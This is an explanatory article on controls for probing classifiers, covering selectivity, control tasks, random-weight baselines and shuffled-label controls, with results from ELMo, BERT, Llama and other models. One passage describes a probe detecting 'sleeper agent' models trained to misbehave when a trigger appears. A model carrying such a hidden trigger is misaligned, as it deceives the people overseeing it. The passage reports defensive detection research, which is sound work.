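# Controls for probing classifiers: selectivity, description length and false-discovery-rate correction across probe maps

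## What does a probe's accuracy show, and what does it leave open?

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a statement. Training the probe does not change the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) traces the practice to work from about 2015 on word vectors and, soon afterwards, on translation systems, whose internal vectors nobody knew how to interpret. Probing has since spread to every kind of language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the most widely used tools for interpreting a network's internal activations.

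Part of the appeal of probing is that an experiment produces a single number, the probe's accuracy, but it is less clear what that number means. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what to compare it to. Most of the methods in this field are attempts to answer these questions.

### From text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is called the input's representation at that layer. In Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, a representation is 4,096 numbers long. A person can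 learn nothing by looking at those numbers, so researchers use a probe to analyze them.

A researcher first freezes the network's weights, then runs labelled examples through the network and records each example's representation at a chosen layer. She trains the probe on some of these representations and their labels, and scores it on the pairs she held back. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on test data.

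A probe can score well on test examples just because they are built on passages that also appear in its training data. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a probe has to identify which of nine sentences the experimenters injected into a model's activations. To prevent this overlap, one of the paper's experiments splits the data into five parts, keeps all examples built on the same passage in the same part, and uses each part in turn as the test set.

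The two main kinds of probe are linear probes and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probes. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the representation, A holds one row of weights for each label and b is a set of offsets. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus its offset, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probe divides the space of representations with one flat cut. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer between the representation and the scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the version with one hidden layer as softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative values to zero. Setting negative values to zero lets the probe draw curved and broken boundaries.

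A hidden layer also makes the probe much bigger. For a representation of 4,096 numbers and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has about 184,000 adjustable weights, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 4.1 million. Researchers have long disagreed over which to prefer. Some favour linear probes because they want to find information that is easy to extract, and worry that a complex probe will compute things the network never did. Others favour MLPs because a network might well encode a useful property in a non-linear way, which a linear probe would miss.

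### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose a probe for part of speech gets 95% of held-out words right. Three explanations fit this result. The one the researcher hopes for is that the network represents part of speech, meaning that training has arranged the activations so that nouns are in one region and verbs in another.

A probe may be accurate because it learned the task itself, using other information in the activations. For part of speech, the obvious candidate is the identity of the word, since "the" is always a determiner and most words have one tag that they carry most of the time. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, built a lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag in the training data. The table uses no neural network and is right 89.9% of the time. A probe can learn much the same table in its own weights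 from any representation that lets it recover the word. More generally, Hewitt and Liang argue that a flexible enough probe, given enough labelled examples, can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing about its input, and this is equally true of the raw text.

The same worry applies to properties of whole sentences, and some recent studies measure it. For one of its moral-judgement datasets, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that uses only weighted word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probes Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for five properties, including whether the model will answer a question correctly. On questions about things that predate the model's training cut-off, the correctness probe beats always guessing the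 more common label, but most of that margin disappears against a baseline that uses features of the prompt.

The other explanation is luck. On a test set of 200 sentences, half of them true and half false, a probe that has learned nothing and guesses at random will still get 57% or more right about once in 35 tries. For a truth probe, 57% would be a weak result, but for a subtle property in a middle layer, it can look like early evidence that the layer encodes the property.

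These two explanations call for different tools. Control tasks and codelength address the possibility that the probe learned the task by itself. In a control task, the probe has to learn labels that the experimenter drew at random for each word, which measures how much it can learn unaided. Codelength is the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, and it penalizes the probe for complexity. Significance tests address luck by calculating how often chance alone would produce such a good score, and false-discovery-rate (FDR) correction does the same for many scores at once. Neither pair of tools can replace the other. The lookup table's 89.9% is not due to luck, and a probe that reproduces it on a large test set will pass any test against chance.

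### The random-weight baseline

Before any of these controls, researchers had a simpler check called a random-weight baseline. They trained the same probe on a network with the same architecture, but with its weights still at their random starting values. If the probe does nearly as well on this network, the original network's training can explain little of the probe's accuracy.

Zhang and Bowman made the best-known early comparison of probes on trained and untrained networks. They trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before the transformer, on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word. They then trained MLP probes to tag parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 50,000 annotated newspaper sentences. Probes on the best trained network reached 97.0% accuracy. Probes on two untrained networks reached 93.7% and 93.8%,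 which was higher than for networks trained to reproduce their own input.

A probe can get useful information from a network with random weights because the weights scramble the input without erasing it. Different words still get different vectors, and each vector carries traces of the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe, with so many labelled sentences to learn from, was memorising combinations of words along with their tags. If so, the untrained networks should lose the most accuracy when the probe has little training data, and they did. With 1% of the probe's training data, the first layer of the untrained networks gave 74.5%, below the lookup table's 81.8%, while the best trained network still gave 94.8%. The gap between trained and untrained networks grew from about 3 points to about 20.

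They also trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the representation of the current one, and the untrained networks beat all the trained ones. The untrained representations therefore contained the information about word identity that a probe would need to memorise. This does not quite show that the part-of-speech probe relied on that information, but together with the data experiment it makes a good case. The result also counts in favour of the trained networks, because their representations are better for tagging words even though they are worse for identifying them.

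At least some of the difference in probe accuracy between layers comes from the architecture rather than from what the networks learned. In most of the trained networks, the first layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than the second. The untrained networks showed the same pattern (about 94% against 90%).

The 2018 percentages come from outdated models and should not be assumed to hold for a current transformer, but the baseline is still useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies it to BERT, a transformer from 2018, by comparing the trained model with 100 random reinitialisations. When the task is classifying the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, yet no layer is statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For part of speech, only the middle layers are distinguishable. The other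 layers can still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the embeddings and is preserved through random layers. The comparison therefore isolates what training added, which is narrower than what the activations contain, and papers should say which of the two they are claiming.

### Decodable and used

A property is decodable from a network's activations if a probe can predict it from them. The network uses the property if that information affects what the network does later. A property can be decodable without being used because, as Barez and colleagues note, a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

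Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes to read a person's birth year from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. To test a direction, one can take someone born in the 1920s, replace their value along it with that of someone born in the 1980s, and see whether the model's predicted decade moves towards the 1980s. The probe fitted by ordinary least squares matched the birth years more closely than any of the alternatives, but replacing values along its direction hardly moved the prediction. The error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less well but reduced the error to 7.1.

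The algebra explains why. Along each principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight equals

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, zero for ordinary least squares. In a direction where the activations barely vary, the variance is close to zero. A trace of accidental covariance, divided by almost nothing, becomes an enormous weight. The probe ends up pointing along directions that do little or nothing in the network.

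Testing on held-out data does not always reveal that a probe's direction has little effect on the model's output. It did for Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new data. But in Emneby and colleagues' second experiment, on a toy transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one, even though its direction had virtually no effect on the output. This evidence comes from one language model and one toy transformer, and the probes predicted quantities, whereas most probes sort inputs into classes.

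*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers. It breaks a model's activations into many separate features and finds that disturbing those only the probe relies on changes the probe's reading but not the model's true-or-false answers. Some features affect both. Older results are also mixed. Belinkov reports one experiment in which using a probe for subject–verb agreement to change the activations improved the model's grammar, and another in which removing easily decoded properties often did the model little harm.

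Control tasks, codelength, random-weight baselines, significance tests and FDR correction all compare labels with recorded activations, so they cannot show whether the model uses the information a probe decodes. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the model's output.

Decodability is enough when a probe only has to raise an alarm at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. It uses a single direction in the activations to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, and it scores above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

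### The probe map

Researchers rarely train just one probe, at one layer, for one property. Training the same probe at every layer takes little work, and repeating this for other properties takes little more. The results form a probe map, a table with one row per property and one column per layer. Each cell holds the result of the probe for that property at that layer. For 50 properties and a network with 32 layers, the map has 1,600 cells.

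People use probe maps to see how accuracy varies across layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, for example, reports the first layer at which accuracy reaches 60%, the layer where it peaks and the share of layers at 60% or above. Claims of this kind are less reliable than they look. For one of the five properties in the Qwen3-1.7B study, the layers within one standard deviation of peak accuracy span nearly the whole network, so the location of the peak means very little. Selecting the best layer also creates a multiple-comparisons problem. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which alters the activations of a 32-layer model one layer at a time, has to correct its statistics because it selects the best layer from 32 candidates.

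If none of the 50 properties had anything to do with the activations, every probe would be guessing at random. With each cell tested on its own 200 sentences, about 45 of the 1,600 cells would still show 57% accuracy or better, and they would be scattered about the map. A probe that reads word identity can instead fill most of a row with high scores, because the word may be recoverable at many layers in succession. A researcher would expect the same pattern if the network did represent the property.

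## How does a control task measure what a probe can learn by itself?

A row of high scores may come from the network or from the probe memorising words, and to tell which, we need to know how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task, which keeps the sentences, representations and set of labels from the real task but assigns the labels at random. The network cannot have learned these labels during training, because they did not exist until the experimenter drew them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

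### How to build a control task

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of a type, so "a dog saw a cat" has five tokens and four types. A control task needs structure, meaning that a token's label depends only on its type, and randomness, meaning that the experimenter draws each type's label independently of the others.

For part of speech, the experimenter goes through the vocabulary, draws one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags for each word type, and relabels the whole corpus accordingly, training and test data alike. Suppose that "run" happens to get the tag for prepositions:

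| Sentence | Real tag of "run" | Control tag of "run" |
|---|---|---|
| They run every morning | verb, present tense | preposition |
| The run was long | noun, singular | preposition |
| She will run home | verb, base form | preposition |

A probe trained on the first two sentences can label "run" correctly in the third. Grammatical context doesn't help, because the control tag is the same whether "run" is a noun or a verb. If C(v) is the tag drawn for word type v, the control tags for a sentence x₁, …, x_T are C(x₁), …, C(x_T). Hewitt and Liang draw each tag with the frequency it has in the real data.

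A control task gives each word one random label and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can memorise the label in training and use it again in the test. If every token had its own random label, "run" could be a preposition in one sentence and a number in the next. No probe could then beat chance on held-out sentences, and the task would measure nothing useful.

To solve a control task, the probe has to identify each word from its representation and then produce that word's label. Accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same probe will score lower on a layer where words are harder to tell apart.

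The second control task in the paper concerns dependency edges, which link every word except the root of the sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "a dog saw a cat", the head of both "dog" and "cat" is "saw". The probe predicts the position of each word's head, from 1 to the length of the sentence. For the control, Hewitt and Liang give each word type one of three behaviours with equal probability: it always points to itself, to the first word or to the last word. They don't give it a fixed random position because shorter sentences might not have a word there. If "a" is assigned the last word, "dog" and "cat" the first word and "saw" itself, the control labels for the example are 5, 1, 3, 5, 1. These labels do not form a tree, but the real task also scores each word separately, so both tasks allow the same outputs.

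No probe can get every control label right. When a word in the test data never occurs in the training data, the probe has had no chance to learn its label and can only guess. If c is the share of test tokens whose type also occurs in training, the highest accuracy to expect is

c + (1 − c) × chance.

With c at 95% and a one-in-ten chance of guessing right, this ceiling is 95.5%. The ceiling depends on how the researcher splits the data. If few of the test words appear in the training data, control accuracy will be low however much the probe can memorise.

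### Selectivity

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo builds a vector for each word from its spelling and passes these vectors through two layers of LSTMs, which process the sentence in both directions. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer's output for 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, and measured accuracy on the treebank's separate development set.

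For part of speech, the paper compares a linear probe with MLPs that have one hidden layer (MLP-1) or two (MLP-2), each of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, a bilinear probe takes the place of the linear one. It scores each candidate head by combining the candidate's representation hⱼ with the word's own representation hᵢ through a matrix of weights, as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, and the candidate with the highest score is its prediction. With no limits on the probes beyond these defaults, the results were:

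| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The MLP-1 probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on part-of-speech tagging, but more than 21 points higher on the control task, because its hidden layer gives it much more capacity to memorise arbitrary tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain on the real task may come from this extra capacity rather than from information in ELMo that the linear probe missed. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right. Accuracy is measured over tokens, and a few common words make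 up a large share of any text, so a probe can get many tokens right by memorising the tags of those words.

On dependency edges, the MLP-1 did slightly better on the random task than on the real one. Finding a word's head is harder than remembering which of three rules the word was assigned. Here, though, the MLPs were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task, so choosing the more selective probe means losing some accuracy.

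Low selectivity means that accuracy alone is weak evidence about the network, which may still represent the property. Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the network rather than from the probe's memory. The MLP-1's control accuracy of 92.8% shows that it could have memorised labels for most words, but not that it did so when the labels were real and a simpler rule was available. Memory for words also can't explain all of its 97.3% accuracy on the real task, since Zhang and Bowman's lookup table gets only about 90%.

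### Limiting what a probe can memorise

The obvious way to keep a probe from memorising too much is to make it smaller. Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of limiting capacity and, for most of them, found settings that lowered accuracy on the control task while barely reducing accuracy on the real task.

The best results on part of speech came from making the probe compress the representation into a few numbers. An MLP-1 with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 still got 97.2% of the real tags right, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. The linear probe has no hidden layer to shrink, but its weight matrix can be split into two factors, the first of which reduces the representation to 10 numbers. This restriction raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

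A likely reason is that the real tags have regularities that the probe can use. If the activations of all plural nouns are similar in some respect, one direction is enough to label thousands of words. The control task has no such regularities, so the probe has to learn each word's label separately, which takes more capacity.

A smaller training set also helped on part of speech, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn a separate label for every word. But on dependency edges, cutting the training data considerably lowered accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better there. It raised the MLP-1's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech but improved the MLPs on dependency edges.

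Most researchers at the time used dropout, which sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, but it proved unreliable. The table gives accuracy on the real task, then selectivity, for the default probes, the same probes with a dropout rate of 0.4, and probes with settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand using control tasks.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked |
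|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

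Dropout made both MLPs slightly less selective on part of speech. It is meant to reduce overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. But a probe that has memorised the control label of "run" will also get "run" right in new sentences, so its score on held-out data doesn't reveal the memorisation. The usual practice of regularising a probe until its training and test scores agree therefore does not make it selective.

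With dropout, the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 16.7, more than twice its selectivity with the hand-picked setting. This contradicts the paper's statement that the hand-picked settings did better in every case. No method worked over a wide range of settings, so a researcher who wants to use an MLP has to search for a good setting and check it against a control task. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective even without such a search.

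Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on part of speech and compared their errors by hand. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the difference is subtle. But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the treebank labels it singular. The paper suggests, but does not test, that an MLP can detect a plural ending and a proper name separately and then combine the two, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the "plural proper noun" label is partly constructed by the MLP itself.

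### Comparing layers

Researchers before 2019 had repeatedly found that ELMo's first layer gives better part-of-speech accuracy than its second, which could mean that the first layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang ran the control task on both layers and on an untrained encoder, which passes ELMo's word vectors through LSTMs with random weights. Each control accuracy below is the part-of-speech accuracy minus the selectivity.

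| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP-1: real | MLP-1: control | MLP-1: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With either probe, layer 1 gives higher accuracy but lower selectivity than layer 2. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 6.0 points on the control task, so its selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, and a probe can identify words from it more easily. Since word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, this could explain layer 1's slightly higher accuracy even if both layers represent part of speech equally well.

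With the MLP-1 probe, the untrained encoder scores 97.1% on part-of-speech tagging, slightly more than ELMo's second layer, so comparing their accuracy shows no benefit from training. On the control task, however, the same probe gets 95.5% of the random labels right from the untrained encoder and 88.2% from layer 2, which means that words are much harder to memorise from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 must rely more on something the network learned. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the whole rise in selectivity from layer 1 to layer 2 comes from the fall in control accuracy, and a layer can lose information about word identity without gaining any about part of speech.

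For dependency edges, the results are less consistent than the paper's text suggests. The MLP-1 is more selective on layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0), but the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2). The bilinear probe is also about 5 points more accurate on layer 1. On the untrained encoder, both probes do better on the random task than on the real one, by 4.3 points for the bilinear probe and 9.0 for the MLP-1.

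These results suggest that when accuracy in a row of a probe map changes from one layer to the next, the cause may be a change in how easily the probe can identify words. One control score for the whole row would not show this, because control accuracy also changes with depth. Every cell therefore needs its own control probe, which doubles the number of probes to train, and each property needs its own control labels because its label set is different. It is also best to report real and control accuracy side by side, because selectivity alone does not show which of the two has changed.

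### Selectivity in current language models

Current transformers have dozens of layers and far more training data than ELMo, which had two LSTM layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), the largest study to compute type-level selectivity on newer models, probed every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. One set of probes predicts a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. Another predicts its lexeme, or dictionary word, so "walk" and "walked" have the same label. The control task assigns a random class to each distinct word form.

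Inflection stays easy to read throughout, with linear probes scoring between 90% and 100% at nearly every depth in English. Selectivity is between 40 and 60 points across models and languages, with Russian and German at the upper end. A probe that gets only around half of the random labels right could hardly have scored above 90% on the real ones by memorising individual word forms. The activations must share something across, say, all past-tense forms, though it could be superficial. Many of these models split words into pieces, and Li and Subramani probe the last piece, which may just be an ending such as "ed". But BERT splits only about 7% of the English words and shows the same pattern, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

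Lexeme accuracy starts high, at 80% to 100% in English, and falls with depth. In Turkish it drops from 95% to 25%. Selectivity is close to zero at every depth, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real task is itself very close to a control task. The Chinese data contain 11,237 distinct word forms and 11,184 lexemes, so in either task the probe has to learn almost one arbitrary label per form. The two accuracies could hardly differ, whatever the network represents. English, with 11,720 forms and 7,848 lexemes, leaves somewhat more room for a difference. Li and Subramani add that lexeme prediction has far more classes than inflection and that rare words account for many of the errors, so task difficulty may explain part of the contrast between lexeme and inflection results.

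Linear probes are on average more selective than MLPs for the newer models, as they were for ELMo. Li and Subramani find this for both lexemes and inflection when they compare a linear probe with an MLP with 64 hidden units. For lexemes, the MLP is more accurate but less selective. For inflection, the selectivity gap varies a lot and is sometimes close to zero.

They also followed two models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, through training. Selectivity for inflection rises within the first few checkpoints and then stays near its final value. For lexemes, accuracy tends to fall as training continues while selectivity slowly increases, much as the two measures move in opposite directions between ELMo's layers.

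Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of part-of-speech data for African languages. They followed the original method, including drawing tags according to their real frequencies, and trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on seven masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. In five of the six languages tested, selectivity was positive at every layer. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, levelled off in the deeper layers and dipped slightly at the end. One would expect this pattern if the network builds up syntactic information, but losing information about word identity would also raise selectivity.

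Igbo was the exception, with selectivity between −0.8 and 7.6 even at each model's best layer. For isiXhosa, the best layers reached between 30.9 and 43.1. Comparisons between languages need care because isiXhosa joins many prefixes and suffixes into long words, so more of its test words are likely to be missing from the training data. This would lower the ceiling on control accuracy and raise selectivity for reasons unrelated to the models. Comparing models on the same language is safer because the data and the ceiling are the same. AfroXLMR-large, adapted from a general multilingual model to 17 African languages, was more selective than the original in all six languages. For Luganda, which neither model was trained on, selectivity rose from 20.0 to 27.0.

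The ceiling also affects *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which studies how properties emerge during training. It uses selectivity to measure how decodable 12 properties are at every layer of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and at 19 points in training. Seven of the properties are classes, such as part of speech, and their training and test data share word types, so a control probe can score well by memorising. The other five are statistics of short word sequences, such as a token's probability given the previous token. For these, the control task gives each distinct sequence a random value, and no sequence appears in both the training and test data. A control probe has nothing to carry over from training, so its score should be close to zero or below, which leaves selectivity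 close to the raw score. A selectivity of 0.6 therefore means different things in the two groups, and one map should not rank them against each other.

In the smaller model, Wang and colleagues also probed whether the coming verb should be singular or plural, using control labels that depend on the last token before the verb. Selectivity rose fastest at around training step 300 of 143,000. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400, well after the probe could decode the verb's number.

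A control task is arguably unnecessary if the training and test data share no words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues this for its probes of character counting, which are trained on one set of words and tested on another. A probe that memorised a count for each training word would score at chance on the new words, so a high score rules out that kind of memorising.

Assigning random labels by word also does not suit every property. A news topic belongs to a whole article, and a name such as "New York" covers more than one word, so it is unclear which unit should get the random label. Aduah and Meyer used networks with random weights instead for both kinds of task. Random labels can also be assigned to something other than words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, every state at a given position in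 a model's chain of reasoning has the same random label.

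## Which control rules out which rival explanation?

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures memorisation because its random labels carry over from the training data to the test data. Several recent studies use a simpler control. They shuffle the labels among the examples, train the same probe on the shuffled labels and subtract its held-out accuracy from that of the probe trained on the true labels. They call the difference selectivity and cite Hewitt and Liang, but it is a different quantity.

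### Shuffling labels example by example

After such a shuffle, a test example's label is independent of its activations and of the training data. A probe that predicts label k is right with probability pₖ, the share of examples with that label, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common label. This limit applies both to a linear probe and to an MLP that has memorised every training label. Subtracting the control accuracy therefore gives only the real probe's accuracy above chance.

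The choice of control can change the result a lot. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, used the word-level control to check an MLP probe for part of speech. The probe got 96% of the real tags right and 63% of the random ones, a selectivity of 33 points. There were 17 possible tags, so if they had drawn a new random tag for every token, the control would have scored about 6% and the apparent selectivity would have been about 90 points. The 63% may understate how much this probe can memorise, because they trained it on the random tags for only as many steps as the real task had needed.

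*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses shuffled labels as a control for probes of small transformers that follow a path. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and gives a starting node and a number of hops, and the model must name the final node. The paper fits linear probes at every layer to predict each node along the way. It defines selectivity as a probe's held-out accuracy minus that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, and counts a node as decodable where this difference is at least 0.5.

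The control accuracy should be about 1/16, or 0.06, but in some cells it is as high as 0.19, which is too far above chance to be sampling error on 5,000 held-out queries. The paper doesn't explain this, but the scoring may be responsible. If the activations form 16 tight clusters, one for each node, and the control probe is trained on shuffled labels but tested on the real ones, it will assign an arbitrary node to each cluster. Some of these assignments may be correct by chance, and three correct clusters out of 16 would give 0.19. Averaging over several shuffles would remove this effect.

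Memorisation is a minor threat when every prompt has a new cycle and all queries from one prompt stay on the same side of the split, because remembering a path from the training data then doesn't help on the test data. Some of the paper's maps come from an earlier split that allowed queries from one prompt on both sides, and a shuffled-label control cannot detect this leak. For one network, Sesodia and colleagues ran the probes under both splits, and the layers at which nodes first became decodable hardly changed. They also ran the probes on an untrained network, where accuracy stayed within 0.008 of chance. This suggests that the probes do not work out the path by themselves, and it is better evidence for that than the shuffled-label control.

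Shuffled labels also cannot show that a probe has found the intended property. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) train linear probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short texts. As controls, they randomise either the labels or the input tokens in the training and validation data, then score the probe on the original test set. They interpret a drop in accuracy with random labels as a sign that the probe relies on a meaningful rather than superficial relation between activations and labels.

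But shuffling the labels destroys superficial relations too. If most of the ambition examples contained the word "goal", a probe that only detected "goal" would do well on the real labels and fall to chance on the shuffled ones. Random tokens have the same problem, because they remove the word along with the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues built their data in a way that does help. A language model wrote the examples in pairs, one with the concept and one without, both modelled on the same sentence from a book. This makes it harder for a probe to infer the label from sentence structure, though it can still do so from individual words.

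### Choosing what to randomise

To test a rival explanation, a researcher first names the nuisance variable, which is whatever besides the property itself might explain the probe's score. It could be the word, its position, the sentence template, the topic or the source document. She then draws a random label for each value of this variable, matching the label frequencies in the real data, and gives every example the label drawn for its value. Finally, she trains the same probe on these labels, with the same settings and data split. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the nuisance variable is the word.

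The ceiling on control accuracy still applies, but it now depends on the share of test examples whose value also occurs in training. Shuffling labels example by example amounts to giving every example its own value. No test value then occurs in training, so that share is zero and the ceiling is chance accuracy.

If no source document appears in both the training and test data, a control that gives each document a random label is useless but also unnecessary. The same is true of a control that gives each word a random label when the training and test data share no words. Documents in the two sets can still share a topic or an author, and those would need their own controls.

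If the nuisance variable has only a few values, one random assignment of labels to those values is not enough. Three templates and two labels, for example, allow only eight assignments. Two of these give every template the same label, and another may closely match the real labels. Averaging over several random assignments, or over all eight, makes the control depend less on chance.

Assigning a random label to each value of a nuisance variable shows how well the probe could memorise that variable, but not how much it helps to predict the real labels. The researcher can measure the latter by shuffling the real labels among examples that share a value. If the variable is topic, each topic keeps the same proportion of positive examples, but which examples are positive becomes random. The probe can then beat chance only by recognising the topic and using how common each label is within it. If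 topic fully determines the label, the shuffle changes nothing, so the gap between accuracy on real and shuffled labels is zero. No control can then separate topic from property, and the researcher needs different data.

### Position in a chain of reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both methods, with position as the nuisance variable. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B solve 25 kinds of reasoning task step by step, and recorded the hidden states at every token of the reasoning. They then copied each state into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. A linear probe then predicts this label from the state alone, for questions that were not in its training data.

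The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Since states from early in the reasoning recover more often than later ones, a probe could score well above that just by detecting a state's position.

The study's "origin control" gives each position a random label. The "within-position control" shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. The table shows the averages and some individual tasks, with control scores calculated from the real scores and selectivities in the paper.

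| Model and task | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average of 25 tasks | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Llama, multistep arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| Llama, school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.773 | 0.554 | 0.574 |
| Llama, true-or-false logic | 0.709 | 0.609 | 0.508 |
| Qwen, average of 25 tasks | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |
| Qwen, tracking three swapped objects | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.532 |
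| Qwen, judging causes | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 |

Mean selectivity against the origin control is 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen. Against the within-position control, it is 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Position is therefore a poor explanation for most of the results, since a probe that can use only each position's success rate does little better than guessing.

The averages hide some large differences. For Llama on multistep arithmetic, the success rate at each position is enough to give an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly halfway from chance to the real score. For Qwen on the swapped objects, the probe can reach 0.71 by memorising arbitrary position labels, but the real success rates give only 0.53. The small origin gap on this task could make it look as though the probe relied on position, even though position barely predicts success.

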